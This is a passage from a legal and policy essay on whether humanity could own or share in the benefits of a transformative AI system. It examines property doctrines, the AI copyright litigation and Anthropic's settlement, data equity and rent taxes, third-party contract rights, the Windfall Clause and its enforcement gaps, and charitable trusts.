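A contributor might go to court after the declaration and argue that the board had only admitted what was already true. The judge would want to know which of the contributor's property is in the system and how it got there.

She might rely on accession, the doctrine that applies when one person adds labour or materials to another's property. In Wetherbee v. Green, a Michigan case from 1871, a man cut down trees that he said he believed he had permission to take, and made them into barrel hoops. The standing timber was worth about $25 and the hoops nearly $700. The court held that someone who had acted in good faith and added that much value could keep the hoops and pay for the timber.

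Accession therefore tends to favour the developer. Fagan recommends it for AI systems with a traceable creator because it gives the system to the creator and protects investment. Someone who deliberately steals a tree can lose the hoops made from it altogether. That rule fits books pirated by a company less well, because the tree is gone once it becomes hoops, while the authors still have their books and their copyrights.

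The law on mixed goods does create shared title, but only for people who owned the goods and handed them over. When farmers store identical grain in one silo, each owns a share of the whole, so a farmer who delivered 100 of 1,000 bushels owns a tenth. A writer, however, keeps her text when a company copies it, and nobody owns the facts or grammar that a model learns from it. Even if a court extended the rule to data, only the people who had supplied data would own shares, in proportion to how much they supplied.

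A claim for unjust enrichment requires the contributor to show that the company gained at her expense and that keeping the gain would be unjust. The usual remedy is money, but if an embezzler buys a house with stolen funds, a court can order him to hold the house for his victim. However, the victim has to trace her money into the house, and nobody can trace one person's posts into a definite part of a model. The law also rarely makes people pay for incidental benefits, such as the view of a neighbour's garden. In the US, a claim that is really about copying usually fails anyway, because federal copyright law displaces it.

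### The copyright suits

Copyright gives some suppliers of training data a legal claim. It protects the wording of a book but not the facts or ideas in it. It belongs to particular authors and publishers. AI companies' main defence in the US is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

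The largest payout so far came from Bartz v. Anthropic, a class action by authors. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Another judge gave final approval in July 2026, by which time authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered (AP, 2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that she rejected arguments that the sum was too small, and calls the settlement the largest known in a US copyright case.

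Payments began in the last week of November. The first instalment was $2,203.56 for each of nearly 450,000 books (Faisal, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, 2026). By default, the author of a traditionally published book gets half of this, about $1,100, and the publisher gets the other half. The first instalment is about 70% of each award, according to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. Anthropic's IPO made the last $450 million due within 30 days (Entangled Text, *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*, 2026).

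The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay doesn't support the idea that contributors own part of the model. The money was for the copyright owners of listed books, and Anthropic paid because of the piracy. By Alsup's reasoning, an author whose book Anthropic had bought and scanned had no claim. If the $1.5 billion were divided equally among everyone alive, each person would get about 18 cents.

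Courts have reached different results elsewhere:

- **Kadrey v. Meta.** The judge ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025, two days after Alsup's ruling. McKool Smith, a law firm that tracks these cases, describes a later attempt by the authors to add a claim that Meta had uploaded pirated books while downloading them.
- **Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence.** Ross used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to train a rival legal research tool. On September 29, 2026 a federal appeals court rejected its fair use defence. This was the first appellate ruling on AI training and fair use, and Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* takes its title from the court's own description of the dispute.
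- **The GitHub programmers' suit.** Another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case about code from public repositories. The programmers hadn't given the court enough notice that they wanted to argue about AI inputs, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*.
- **The OpenAI litigation.** The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and in November 2026 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, as Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, describes.

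The Ross ruling has divided commentators. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with copyright owners, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Ross had built a direct competitor to Westlaw, so the ruling may not extend to a general-purpose model. Earlier in the year, Morrison Foerster's *AI trends for 2026 copyright litigation* (2026) saw a consensus forming among judges that training such a model uses the copied works for a very different purpose, which favours fair use. The OpenAI ruling will matter more. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers in that case assert rights in 10.8 million works. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from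 November 2026*, counts eight new AI suits filed by copyright owners that month.

Even if copyright owners won every case, a court wouldn't make them co-owners of the model. It could award them damages or the infringer's profits, forbid further copying, and order the destruction of infringing copies. US law treats co-authors as joint owners only if they intended to combine their contributions, and a novelist who died in 1990 had no such intention. If the damages bankrupted a company, its creditors could end up with shares in the reorganised business, but those shareholders would be authors, publishers and banks rather than humanity at large.

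### Creating a new right

Since existing law gives contributors no title, some reformers want to create a new right. The 2021 Anthropic memo proposed treating a trained model as a kind of corporate entity in which people would hold equity in proportion to the data they had supplied. Companies would grant the equity voluntarily at first, and it would eventually become a legal right. RadicalxChange calls this data equity and supports it, but notes that no AI company has adopted it. A company that gave away part of its model would compete with others that trained on the same material for free.

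RadicalxChange proposes letting contributors bargain together. Antitrust law generally stops competing sellers from agreeing on a price, so the group wants an exemption for organisations of rights holders, with binding arbitration if talks fail. American farmers have had a similar exemption for their cooperatives since 1922. The Shapley example shows why this could help. But a developer that could train a good enough model on non-members' data would still have more bargaining power, so the organisation would need to represent a large part of the supply.

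Dividing the equity would also be difficult, because calculating a Shapley value for every piece of data takes too much computation. RadicalxChange cites a paper by Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez that instead makes estimates by type of contributor. The contributors' total share depends on the measured relationship between data and performance, and they divide it according to the proportions of the training mixture. In the simplest version, if code made up 30% of the mixture, programmers would get 30% of the contributors' equity.

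Data equity would give contributors a lasting stake instead of a single payment, but it wouldn't give everyone a stake. RadicalxChange accepts this and argues separately for public equity, which society as a whole would hold.

A tax could reach more people. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend heavy taxes on rents, the income from owning something scarce, such as land or a unique dataset, beyond the normal return on investment. Vincent (2026) proposes a "presumptive commons-rent tax", based on the assumption that a highly capable AI system owes much of its value to data that humanity produced in common. A company could reduce its bill by showing that it had acquired data fairly and that this data had produced the system's abilities.

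Suppose a system earns $10 billion a year in rents and the law presumes that half comes from common data. Vincent takes the 50% placeholder from Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for public ownership of AI companies, which rests on the same moral claim. The company starts with a taxable base of $5 billion. If it proves that half of the data that mattered came from licensed or otherwise fair sources, the base falls to $2.5 billion. Its proof would include records of where each dataset came from and how much the company used it, and experiments that changed the data mixture to see which abilities suffered. Independent auditors would check the evidence.

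Putting the burden of proof on the company is sensible, because only the company knows what it trained on. Vincent acknowledges several difficulties, such as measuring capability accurately and keeping auditors independent. Companies might also try to hide their use of common data by training on another model's output, so he would subject synthetic data to the same obligations as its sources.

The tax would still leave title and control with the company, and the governments that collected the revenue would keep it unless they agreed to share it. Vincent would prefer a single global fund but thinks national or regional funds are more realistic. The tax would also shrink as companies bought more licences. A company that licensed all its data would pay people with data to sell and put almost nothing into the fund, so the farmer who has never used the internet would again get nothing.

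## Promising the benefits to humanity by contract

The board's declaration fails as a gift, and most people can't claim a share of the system by having supplied its training data. But the declaration might still bind the company as a promise. The company could keep the system and owe people the benefit, so it wouldn't matter that humanity can't hold title.

Premise 3 correctly limits the rights under a promise to the parties and their intended beneficiaries. A company that wanted to give every living person an enforceable right to money could still probably do so with a well-drafted document. Making the company pay an enormous sum would be harder than creating the right to it.

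### Why a mission statement rarely binds

A promise to the whole world can create a contract. In Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company (1893), the makers of a flu remedy had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used it as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill met both conditions, and the English Court of Appeal made the company pay. The court rejected the company's objection that nobody can contract with everybody, because the company had made an offer to everybody but a contract only with the people who met the conditions.

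The declaration is also addressed to everybody, but Mrs Carlill gave consideration, meaning something in exchange for the promise, when she used the smoke ball as the advertisement asked. The board asked humanity for nothing, so its promise lacks consideration. English courts will still enforce such a promise if the company makes it in a deed, a document formally executed as such, but a press release isn't a deed.

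The promise must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether the company has broken it and what remedy to order. Unlike a promise of a £100 reward, a promise of "the benefit of humanity" is too vague, because a company could claim to have kept it by offering a free chatbot or by selling a new cancer drug at full price.

Finally, a reasonable person must be able to understand the company's words as showing that it intended to be bound. The smoke ball company announced that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Courts usually treat broad statements of corporate purpose as aspiration or advertising. The declaration is more specific than most, but it reads as an announcement that something has already happened, not as a promise to do anything.

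Under section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, people who rely on a promise can sometimes enforce it even if it lacks consideration. A worker who retired early because of the declaration could argue that the company should have expected this and that only enforcement would avoid injustice. She would probably lose, since the declaration doesn't mention paying anyone. Section 90 also lets charities enforce a promised donation without proving that they relied on it, although New York and California still require some reliance. Humanity isn't a charity, but a company could name a charity as the recipient of its promise.

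Public pledges have the same weakness as the declaration. The AI Pledge for Humanity, which has more than 1,000 signers, calls on people who benefit from AI to help build a permanent, unconditional income for everyone. The pledge may well influence the people who sign it, but a farmer in Malawi couldn't sue a signer who did nothing. Even Elon Musk, when he sued over OpenAI's early promises, relied on having given it money rather than on any right he held as a member of humanity.

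### Humanity as a third party

Suppose the board goes further and signs a contract in which an investor provides $10 billion and the company promises to share the system's profits with all of humanity. The investor can enforce this promise, but the rules about third parties determine whether anyone else can.

Under section 302 of the Restatement, an outsider to a contract is an intended beneficiary, with a right to sue, if two conditions hold. Giving her that right must be appropriate to carry out what the parties intended, and the promised performance must either pay a debt that the person receiving the promise owes her or be something that person meant to give her. Anyone else who stands to gain is an incidental beneficiary, with no rights under the contract. In the New York case of Lawrence v. Fox (1859), a man lent Fox $300, and Fox promised to repay it to Lawrence, to whom the lender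 owed the same amount. Lawrence could sue Fox. But if a builder breaks a contract to put up an expensive house, neighbours whose homes would have gained value can't sue.

Courts are reluctant to find that a company meant to give rights to the public at large. In H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co. (1928), a water company had contracted with a city to supply water to its fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down, allegedly because the pressure was too low, and the owner sued. New York's highest court dismissed the claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo thought it improbable that the company had meant to take on a crushing liability to every member of the public.

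Section 313 takes a similar approach to government contracts. A company that promises a government to serve the public is generally not liable to members of the public for the consequences of failing to do so. The main exceptions are contracts that provide for this liability and cases where the government would itself be liable. In Martinez v. Socoma Companies (1974), firms had taken federal money to train and hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles but allegedly didn't do so. The programme was meant to help these residents, but the California Supreme Court held that they were only incidental beneficiaries and couldn't sue. Humanity would probably do no better under a contract that only mentions its benefit.

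Express wording would change the result. Under section 308 of the Restatement, the parties don't have to identify a beneficiary when they sign, so a class can be open and include people not yet born. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term purports to benefit her and the contract doesn't show that the parties meant otherwise. The contract must identify her by name, class or description, but she need not exist yet.

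"All of humanity" is a risky description because it could mean a single body that doesn't exist. "Every human being alive on the date of payment" is much better because judges could easily decide who belongs to that class, and nothing in the Act limits its size. If the contract set a formula for the payment and gave each person a right to enforce it, it would probably satisfy both the English rule and section 302. English law also lets a company make such a promise alone, through a deed poll, which people can enforce if the deed describes them clearly enough.

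Contract law can do no more than this to give effect to the declaration, and the result falls well short of ownership. Each person would have a claim against the company for money, but the company would keep title and control. If it went bankrupt, eight billion people would be unsecured creditors. Few of them would find a small annual payment worth suing over. A board would also hesitate to give eight billion people the right to sue when giving it to one party would achieve nearly the same thing.

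Under the Restatement, the parties to a contract can also usually cancel or alter a beneficiary's rights until she relies on the promise, sues, or agrees to it at their request. The English Act has similar limits, but the contract can reserve a wider power to change the terms.

A prominent AI contract has already changed in this way. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that this provision appeared to end on April 27, 2026. Anyone who had hoped it would keep AGI out of commercial control had no right to object.

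### The Windfall Clause

The best-developed proposal, the Windfall Clause, avoids these problems by making the promise to an organisation. It is a contract in which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. Bostrom coined the phrase, and Cullen O'Keefe began the legal research as an intern at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018, as he recalls in Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the full proposal.

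The company contracts with a "distributor", a body that receives the money and spends it for the common good. The distributor is a legal person, so it can sign the contract, take the payments and sue. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three versions: a fund run by experts that pays for the most effective projects, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a fund that applies AI to the UN's development goals.

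The company's payment depends on its profits before tax as a share of gross world product, the total output of all countries. O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits above 1% of gross world product as a windfall, a threshold that stays meaningful if AI makes the whole economy much larger. Their illustrative rates work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits within its band.

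Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company's profits are 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | The company's profits in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$2,400 billion** | **$250.8 billion** |

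The payment is 0.209% of world output and about 10.5% of the company's profits. Divided equally among 8.2 billion people, it comes to about $31 each per year. That would matter to someone living on $2 a day, but it wouldn't replace a lost salary. If the company's profits were exactly 1% of world output, it would pay only $10.8 billion, or 0.9% of its profits.

The small payments below 1% have a legal purpose, because a company that has paid the distributor for several years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound. They also let both sides test the arrangement while little is at stake. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose estimated profits reached even the 1% rate. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output.

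One objection to the clause is that governments should tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes are often more legitimate and easier to enforce, and they don't intend the clause to replace them. The clause's main advantage is that the distributor could spend the money anywhere, while a national tax mostly helps the country that collects it. They also acknowledge that the clause shares profits without sharing control. A company that paid everything it owed could still decide alone what the system does.

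### Whether directors may sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that Delaware law allows directors to promise away hundreds of billions of dollars, even though they have to act in the company's interests. Delaware corporations have the power to give to charity, and courts usually defer to directors who make an informed decision without a personal stake in it. A donation must be reasonable in size, and courts treat the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In one case, a court approved a settlement that included museum donations, which one side valued at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%.

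The payment in the table is slightly above the 10% guide, and larger windfalls would take it much higher. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should look at the clause's expected cost when the directors sign it, not the amount the company pays decades later. They compare the clause to stock options. In 2005, Facebook was valued at about $100 million and gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay at the time, but the options were probably worth a reasonable amount when Facebook granted them.

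"The Windfall Clause" illustrates the expected cost with a company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is about $650 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave about $447 million that year, so the promise would be generous but not outlandish.

This argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now. If a leading company in 2026 thinks it has a 20% chance of owing the same amount from 2036, the same method gives an expected cost of about $340 billion. Directors could no longer call that cost negligible, though they could still argue that signing reduces the risk of nationalisation and helps them recruit, and a public benefit corporation has more freedom to weigh a public purpose. The more confident a company is of a windfall, the more it expects to give away, and the harder it is to argue that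 signing costs little.

Signing early also helps because a shareholder who objects generally has about three years from the signing to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues also think that a Delaware court would be very unlikely to block the payments once an innocent distributor had a contractual right to them. English law poses no greater obstacle for directors, according to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of an unfinished study of the clause in seven common law jurisdictions.

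### Why a company might want to sign

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) offers a more surprising reason to sign. It adds the clause to an existing model of a race between AI developers. Each developer chooses how much safety to build in, and more safety slows it down. The fastest developer wins, and its level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing. A number *e* between 0 and 1 measures how much the developers mind losing, where 1 means that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

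If the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by an amount *d*, its best choice of safety is *d/e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *d* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If both developers promise to donate half of the prize to causes they like much more than each other (a donation is only 20% as bad as a disaster), losing is less bad, because those causes get half of the prize whoever wins. This lowers *e* to about 0.44 and raises the leader's safety level to 0.45.

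Both companies are better off. On a scale where winning safely and keeping everything is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41, and its rival's from 0.05 to about 0.23. The leader gains despite giving up half the prize because it is much more likely to survive and benefit from the other half.

The calculation works only if each company believes that the other would pay. Bova and colleagues find that companies rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are, which is encouraging, but at that point no company has won the race. A company that has already won safely has nothing more to gain from the clause, and only a court can make it keep its promise.

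### When breaking the promise pays

*England & Wales & Windfalls* treats the lack of good remedies as the clause's most serious problem in English law. The problem is worst if the company breaks the contract before the windfall arrives, for example by selling its most promising technology. The distributor then loses a chance of future payments. English courts can value a lost chance unless it is only "remote speculation". The parties must also have been able to foresee, when they signed, that this kind of loss was not unlikely.

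A judge may well doubt that one company was about to earn more than 1% of the world's output. The doubt would be a little harder to justify today, since investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion in 2026, but a company can be worth that much and never earn $1.2 trillion in a year. The distributor would also have to prove its case with technical evidence that is mostly stored on the company's servers.

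The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, an order that the company do what it promised. English courts grant this at their discretion, and usually only if money wouldn't be an adequate substitute. A promise to pay money is the standard example of a promise for which money is adequate. Courts also refuse the order to anyone who gave no consideration, even if the promise is in a deed, which is a serious problem for the deed poll in favour of every human being.

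A court also will not normally make the company break a contract with an innocent buyer. Suppose the company's largest shareholder privately believes that one division will soon be worth $10 trillion, while the market values it at $500 billion. The company sells the division at the market price to a firm that never signed the clause, takes payment in that firm's shares, and gives those shares to its own shareholders. Even if the whole price counts as profit, the company owes the distributor only $3.8 billion. The shareholders keep their stake in the windfall, and the distributor has no claim on the buyer.

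O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a sale is usually a bad deal for the company. The price counts towards its profits, so shareholders lose out unless the buyer pays at least what the technology is worth, in which case the distributor loses nothing. This is correct if everyone agrees on the value, but it fails when insiders know more than the market or when the buyer is a government willing to wait longer for its returns. The sale would probably breach a duty of good faith, but the distributor would have to prove what the insiders believed. To undo the sale, the distributor would have to show that the buyer also acted in bad faith.

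Other ways to avoid payment are easier to block. The clause can cover every subsidiary's profits, so the company can't hide money by moving it around the group. Paying the windfall out as dividends shouldn't work either, because a company has to count its debts before it pays its shareholders.

The company's incentive can be written as a simple condition. Let *p* be the probability that a court holds the company liable, *A* the award, *C* the legal costs and *S* the sum owed under the clause. If the company cares only about money, it gains by breaking the promise when

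*pA* + *C* < *S*.

Suppose the company that owes $250.8 billion has found an arguable loophole. It has a 40% chance of losing in court, in which case it would have to pay the full amount, and its lawyers cost $1 billion. Breaking the promise would cost it about $101 billion on average, so it would save about $150 billion. Even with a 90% chance of losing, it would save about $24 billion. Paying without a fight would be cheaper only if the company's chance of losing were above 99.6%.

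An early breach is even more tempting. Suppose insiders expect the clause to cost $1 trillion in total, but a judge would put the chance of a windfall at only 1% and award $10 billion. With a 50% chance of liability and $1 billion in costs, selling the technology early has an expected cost to the company of $6 billion and saves it $1 trillion.

The condition leaves out the harm a company can do to itself by not paying. Companies pay most of their debts without a lawsuit because they need people to keep doing business with them, and an AI company that cheated the whole world might lose staff, customers and political protection. In the first example, paying would be worthwhile only if these losses exceeded $150 billion, which they could. An ordinary debtor also pays because *p* is close to 1, since nobody can seriously dispute a signed loan. Whether the AI company pays therefore depends heavily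 on how open the clause is to dispute.

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike raised this problem in 2020. The drafters write the clause years before a windfall that may never come, so they have little money to spend on it. Leike imagined a generous drafting budget of $10 million to protect a $10 trillion windfall. The company could then spend up to a million times as much looking for a way out of the clause.

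He compared this ratio with some of the most lopsided legal battles on record. In the 1990s, American states got tobacco companies to agree to pay $206 billion over 25 years, and the states' lawyers earned more than $8 billion. For a ratio of a million to one, the tobacco companies would have had to spend only $8,000 on their defense. In the McLibel case, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two campaigners, who spent about £30,000, which is still a ratio below 1,000 to one. Leike concluded that nobody knows whether a legal system would hold up under such pressure.

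His figures overstate the gap somewhat. With profits of $11 trillion, a company would owe about $2 trillion under the illustrative rates, so the ratio would be about 200,000 to one. Legal spending also has diminishing returns, because even the best lawyers can't do much when the contract is clear and the judge is honest. But the company could also lobby for a new law, and it would own an AI system that might be better than any lawyer at finding loopholes. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. This is sensible, but it would also depend on the company keeping its promise.

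### Possible repairs

The company could promise shares instead of cash. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over what it promised (specific performance) when that thing is unique, so promising a special class of shares that nobody can buy elsewhere would make such an order more likely. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest bonds that convert into shares only if the company earns a windfall. New investors could still buy shares that rank ahead of the distributor's, which would help the company raise money. However, existing shareholders may have to approve the new class, and the shares would lose much of their value if the company sold its best technology cheaply. In this version the shares would carry no votes, unlike those in some proposals to issue shares to a body that acts for everyone.

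To avoid leaving the size of the loss to a sceptical judge, the contract could send any dispute about it to a panel of specialists in AI, economics and law, whose decisions courts would rarely overturn. However, the company would have a strong incentive to insist on panellists who expect slow progress, and even fair-minded experts disagree widely about the future of AI. The company would also know more about its own systems than the panel did.

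OpenAI and Microsoft tried something similar. According to The IPKat (2026), a blog on intellectual property law, OpenAI could originally declare for itself that it had achieved AGI, but a later version of the agreement required an independent expert panel to verify this. The blog criticises the arrangement as a private mechanism without public accountability, when experts can't agree on how to define AGI. Profits are much easier to measure than AGI, so a panel under the Windfall Clause would have an easier job after a windfall than before one.

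Real consideration would make the clause a bargain instead of a gift and keep specific performance available. The distributor could promise to set up charitable programmes or to publicise the company's generosity. But *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that if several AI companies loudly advertised the clause and urged others to join, a competition regulator might see an agreement to compete less hard, which would make the contracts void. It rates this as unlikely but serious enough to recommend against any duty to publicise. Setting up programmes is therefore the safer promise. A small contribution could still look like a poor exchange for $250 billion, and a judge with discretion might take that into account.

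The contract could also state that a windfall is a realistic possibility, to stop the company from later calling it speculative. A court might strike this out as a penalty, since it could leave the company liable for a vast sum before it had earned anything. A more modest term would require the company to give notice before it sells or licenses important technology, so that the distributor could ask a court to stop the sale. This seems the most useful way to address the problem of the innocent buyer, because it applies before anyone has bought the technology. But it does not help if the company completes a sale in secret, or sells a system without realising what it could become.

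### Whether any company has signed

No major AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause by December 2026. *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, had a deadline of 2025 and resolved as "No". Forecasters had put the chance at 1%.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (Fortune, 2026), but a pledge about their own money doesn't bind the company. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. Pillai (2026) values that stake at $48 billion in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*.

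A 5% stake would give the fund something valuable before any windfall, while the illustrative clause would not. But the clause would give the public more at very high profits. The stake is a claim on roughly 5% of whatever the company earns for its shareholders, while the clause's illustrative rates would take more than 5% once profits passed about 1.3% of world output, or $1.5 trillion a year.

The fund would also be an entity within Anthropic, whereas the clause depends on an outside distributor willing to sue. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that Anthropic and OpenAI have yet to settle how their wealth-sharing plans will work, how transparent they will be, or who will choose the beneficiaries.

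## Holding the system in a charitable trust

Under a contract, the company still owns the system and can run it for its shareholders once it has paid what it owes. A trust imposes a broader duty, because the trustee, who holds title, must use the property itself for someone else's benefit. In a charitable trust, that benefit goes to a public purpose rather than to named people.

A charitable trust is the strongest route that existing law offers the board. An English court ruled in Morice v Bishop of Durham (1804) that a trust generally needs someone for whose benefit a court can enforce it. Charitable trusts are the main exception, because the attorney general can enforce them on the public's behalf. A trust to advance science therefore has no private beneficial owner. Humanity's lack of legal personality would defeat an outright gift, but it is no obstacle to such a trust. Charitable trusts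 have run schools and hospitals for centuries.

### Reading the declaration as a trust

The board could argue that it meant the company to keep title and hold the system in trust for humanity, rather than hand it over. An owner can become a trustee of its own property just by declaring itself one, so this reading avoids the delivery problem that defeated Vivian Kellow.

In California, a charitable trust requires an intention to create a trust, property to hold in it, and a charitable purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied this test to OpenAI in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. A company's directors also need the authority to give the property away.

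An intention to create a trust is harder to show than an intention to make a gift, because courts don't treat a failed gift as a trust. In Richards v Delbridge (1874), a man wrote on the lease of his business premises that he gave it to his infant grandson. The gift failed because he hadn't followed the required formalities, and the English court refused to treat him as a trustee because he had meant to give the lease away, not to hold it for the boy. A statement that an AI system "belongs to" humanity has the same defect, since it doesn't show that the owner means to hold the system for humanity's benefit.

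The board's best answer is T Choithram International v Pagarani (2001). A dying businessman set up a charitable foundation and said that he gave it all his wealth, but he didn't transfer the assets to its trustees. The Privy Council upheld the gift. He was himself a trustee of the foundation, which had no existence apart from its trust, so his words could only mean that he now held his wealth on trust. The board might argue that a gift to humanity can also only mean a trust. But the businessman had signed a trust deed that set out the terms, whereas the board has published only one sentence. It could easily fix this by stating that the company holds the system as trustee, and for what purposes.

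Deciding what property the trust would hold is a bigger problem. The company can put into trust only what it owns, which excludes most of the training data and its staff. It also can't hold in trust a model that doesn't exist yet, so a trust of "this system" might cover little more than an outdated model after a year. A trustee that trained a successor with the trust's own weights and chips would struggle to keep it for itself, because trustees can't profit from trust property. A company that trained the successor with its other assets would have a much better case for keeping it. Putting the whole business, or its shares, into the trust would be wiser.

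"The benefit of humanity" may also be too broad a purpose. English law requires a charitable trust's purposes to be exclusively charitable, and in Chichester Diocesan Fund v Simpson (1944) the House of Lords struck down a bequest for "charitable or benevolent" purposes because some benevolent purposes aren't charitable. American courts are less strict. Under the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of American trust law, charitable purposes include the advancement of knowledge and other purposes that benefit the community. A trust for research, education and the relief of poverty anywhere in the world would probably qualify in both countries. Paying dividends to shareholders would not qualify, so the company couldn't keep running the system for its own profit.

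Authority to transfer the system is the hardest requirement for an ordinary company to meet, because its directors would be giving away the main asset for nothing. Even if most shareholders approved, a dissenter could sue for corporate waste. Founders can avoid this difficulty by starting with a charity, before there are any shareholders to object.

### Trustees' duties and changes of purpose

Trustees have to follow the terms of the trust, take reasonable care, keep the property separate from their own and account for it. Their duty of loyalty is especially strict. For example, a trustee who also owned a start-up could not normally license the AI system to it, even at a fair price, without court approval or clear permission in the trust deed.

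Most large American charities are nonprofit corporations, not trusts. Their directors have duties similar to those of trustees, but the rules on conflicts of interest are looser. A board can often approve a deal with one of its members if that member discloses the interest and the terms are fair.

If a charity's purpose becomes impossible, unlawful or impracticable, a court can replace it with a similar one under a doctrine called cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". In Jackson v. Phillips (1867), a Massachusetts court considered a bequest to turn public opinion against slavery, which the Thirteenth Amendment had since abolished. The court redirected the money to educating freed slaves.

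Courts are much less willing to change a trust's purpose when it has merely become a poor use of the money. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth roughly $10 million for the needy and other charitable purposes in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in America. A takeover then raised their value to more than $250 million. The foundation managing the money asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, and in 1986 a court refused.

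The Buck case is a warning for anyone drafting a trust over transformative AI, which might also become vastly more valuable than its founder expected. If the deed named a small purpose, a judge might hold the trustees to it. If the deed required the trustees to publish every model's weights, and a new model could help people make biological weapons, a judge could probably replace publication with restricted access. But the trustees would need to show that publication had become impracticable or harmful to the purpose, and the model could stop being important before the case ended.

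A nonprofit corporation can change its purposes faster than a charitable trust can, because its board can usually amend its charter without going to court. OpenAI's first certificate of incorporation promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In April 2020, an amendment replaced this with a promise to seek to distribute the technology, according to a motion OpenAI filed in the Musk case (OpenAI, 2025). California courts have treated assets as still subject to the purpose for which a charity received them, but someone has to sue to enforce that purpose.

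### Tax limits on a charity that owns a business

US tax law makes it difficult for some charities to own a large company. In 1969 Congress worried that rich families were using foundations to keep control of their firms. Since then, a private foundation, which typically gets its money from one family or company, has generally been unable to own more than 20% of a business's voting stock, counting the shares its insiders hold. A foundation that receives more as a gift has five years to dispose of the excess, and the tax authorities can allow five more. After that it owes 10% of the excess's value each year, and eventually 200% if it still keeps the excess.

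Suppose the owners of a $1 trillion AI company gave all their voting shares to a new private foundation. The foundation would have to dispose of $800 billion of them within ten years at most, and the buyers would then control the company. If the foundation kept those shares, its first tax bill would be $80 billion.

Congress added an exception in 2018 to accommodate Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. A foundation may keep a business if it owns all the voting stock and didn't buy it, all the profits go to charity, and the business is independent of the donor's family. The exception doesn't suit an AI company, which has to offer its investors a return.

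Public charities, which get broad support from the public, aren't subject to the 20% limit, and OpenAI's nonprofit has reported to the tax authorities as one. But no tax-exempt charity may benefit private people more than incidentally, a rule meant to keep charities from enriching insiders. This rule became a reason to remove the business from the charity's control. The court's order describes a plan that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared with Microsoft in February 2022. One of its aims was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk".

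### Why the public can't sue

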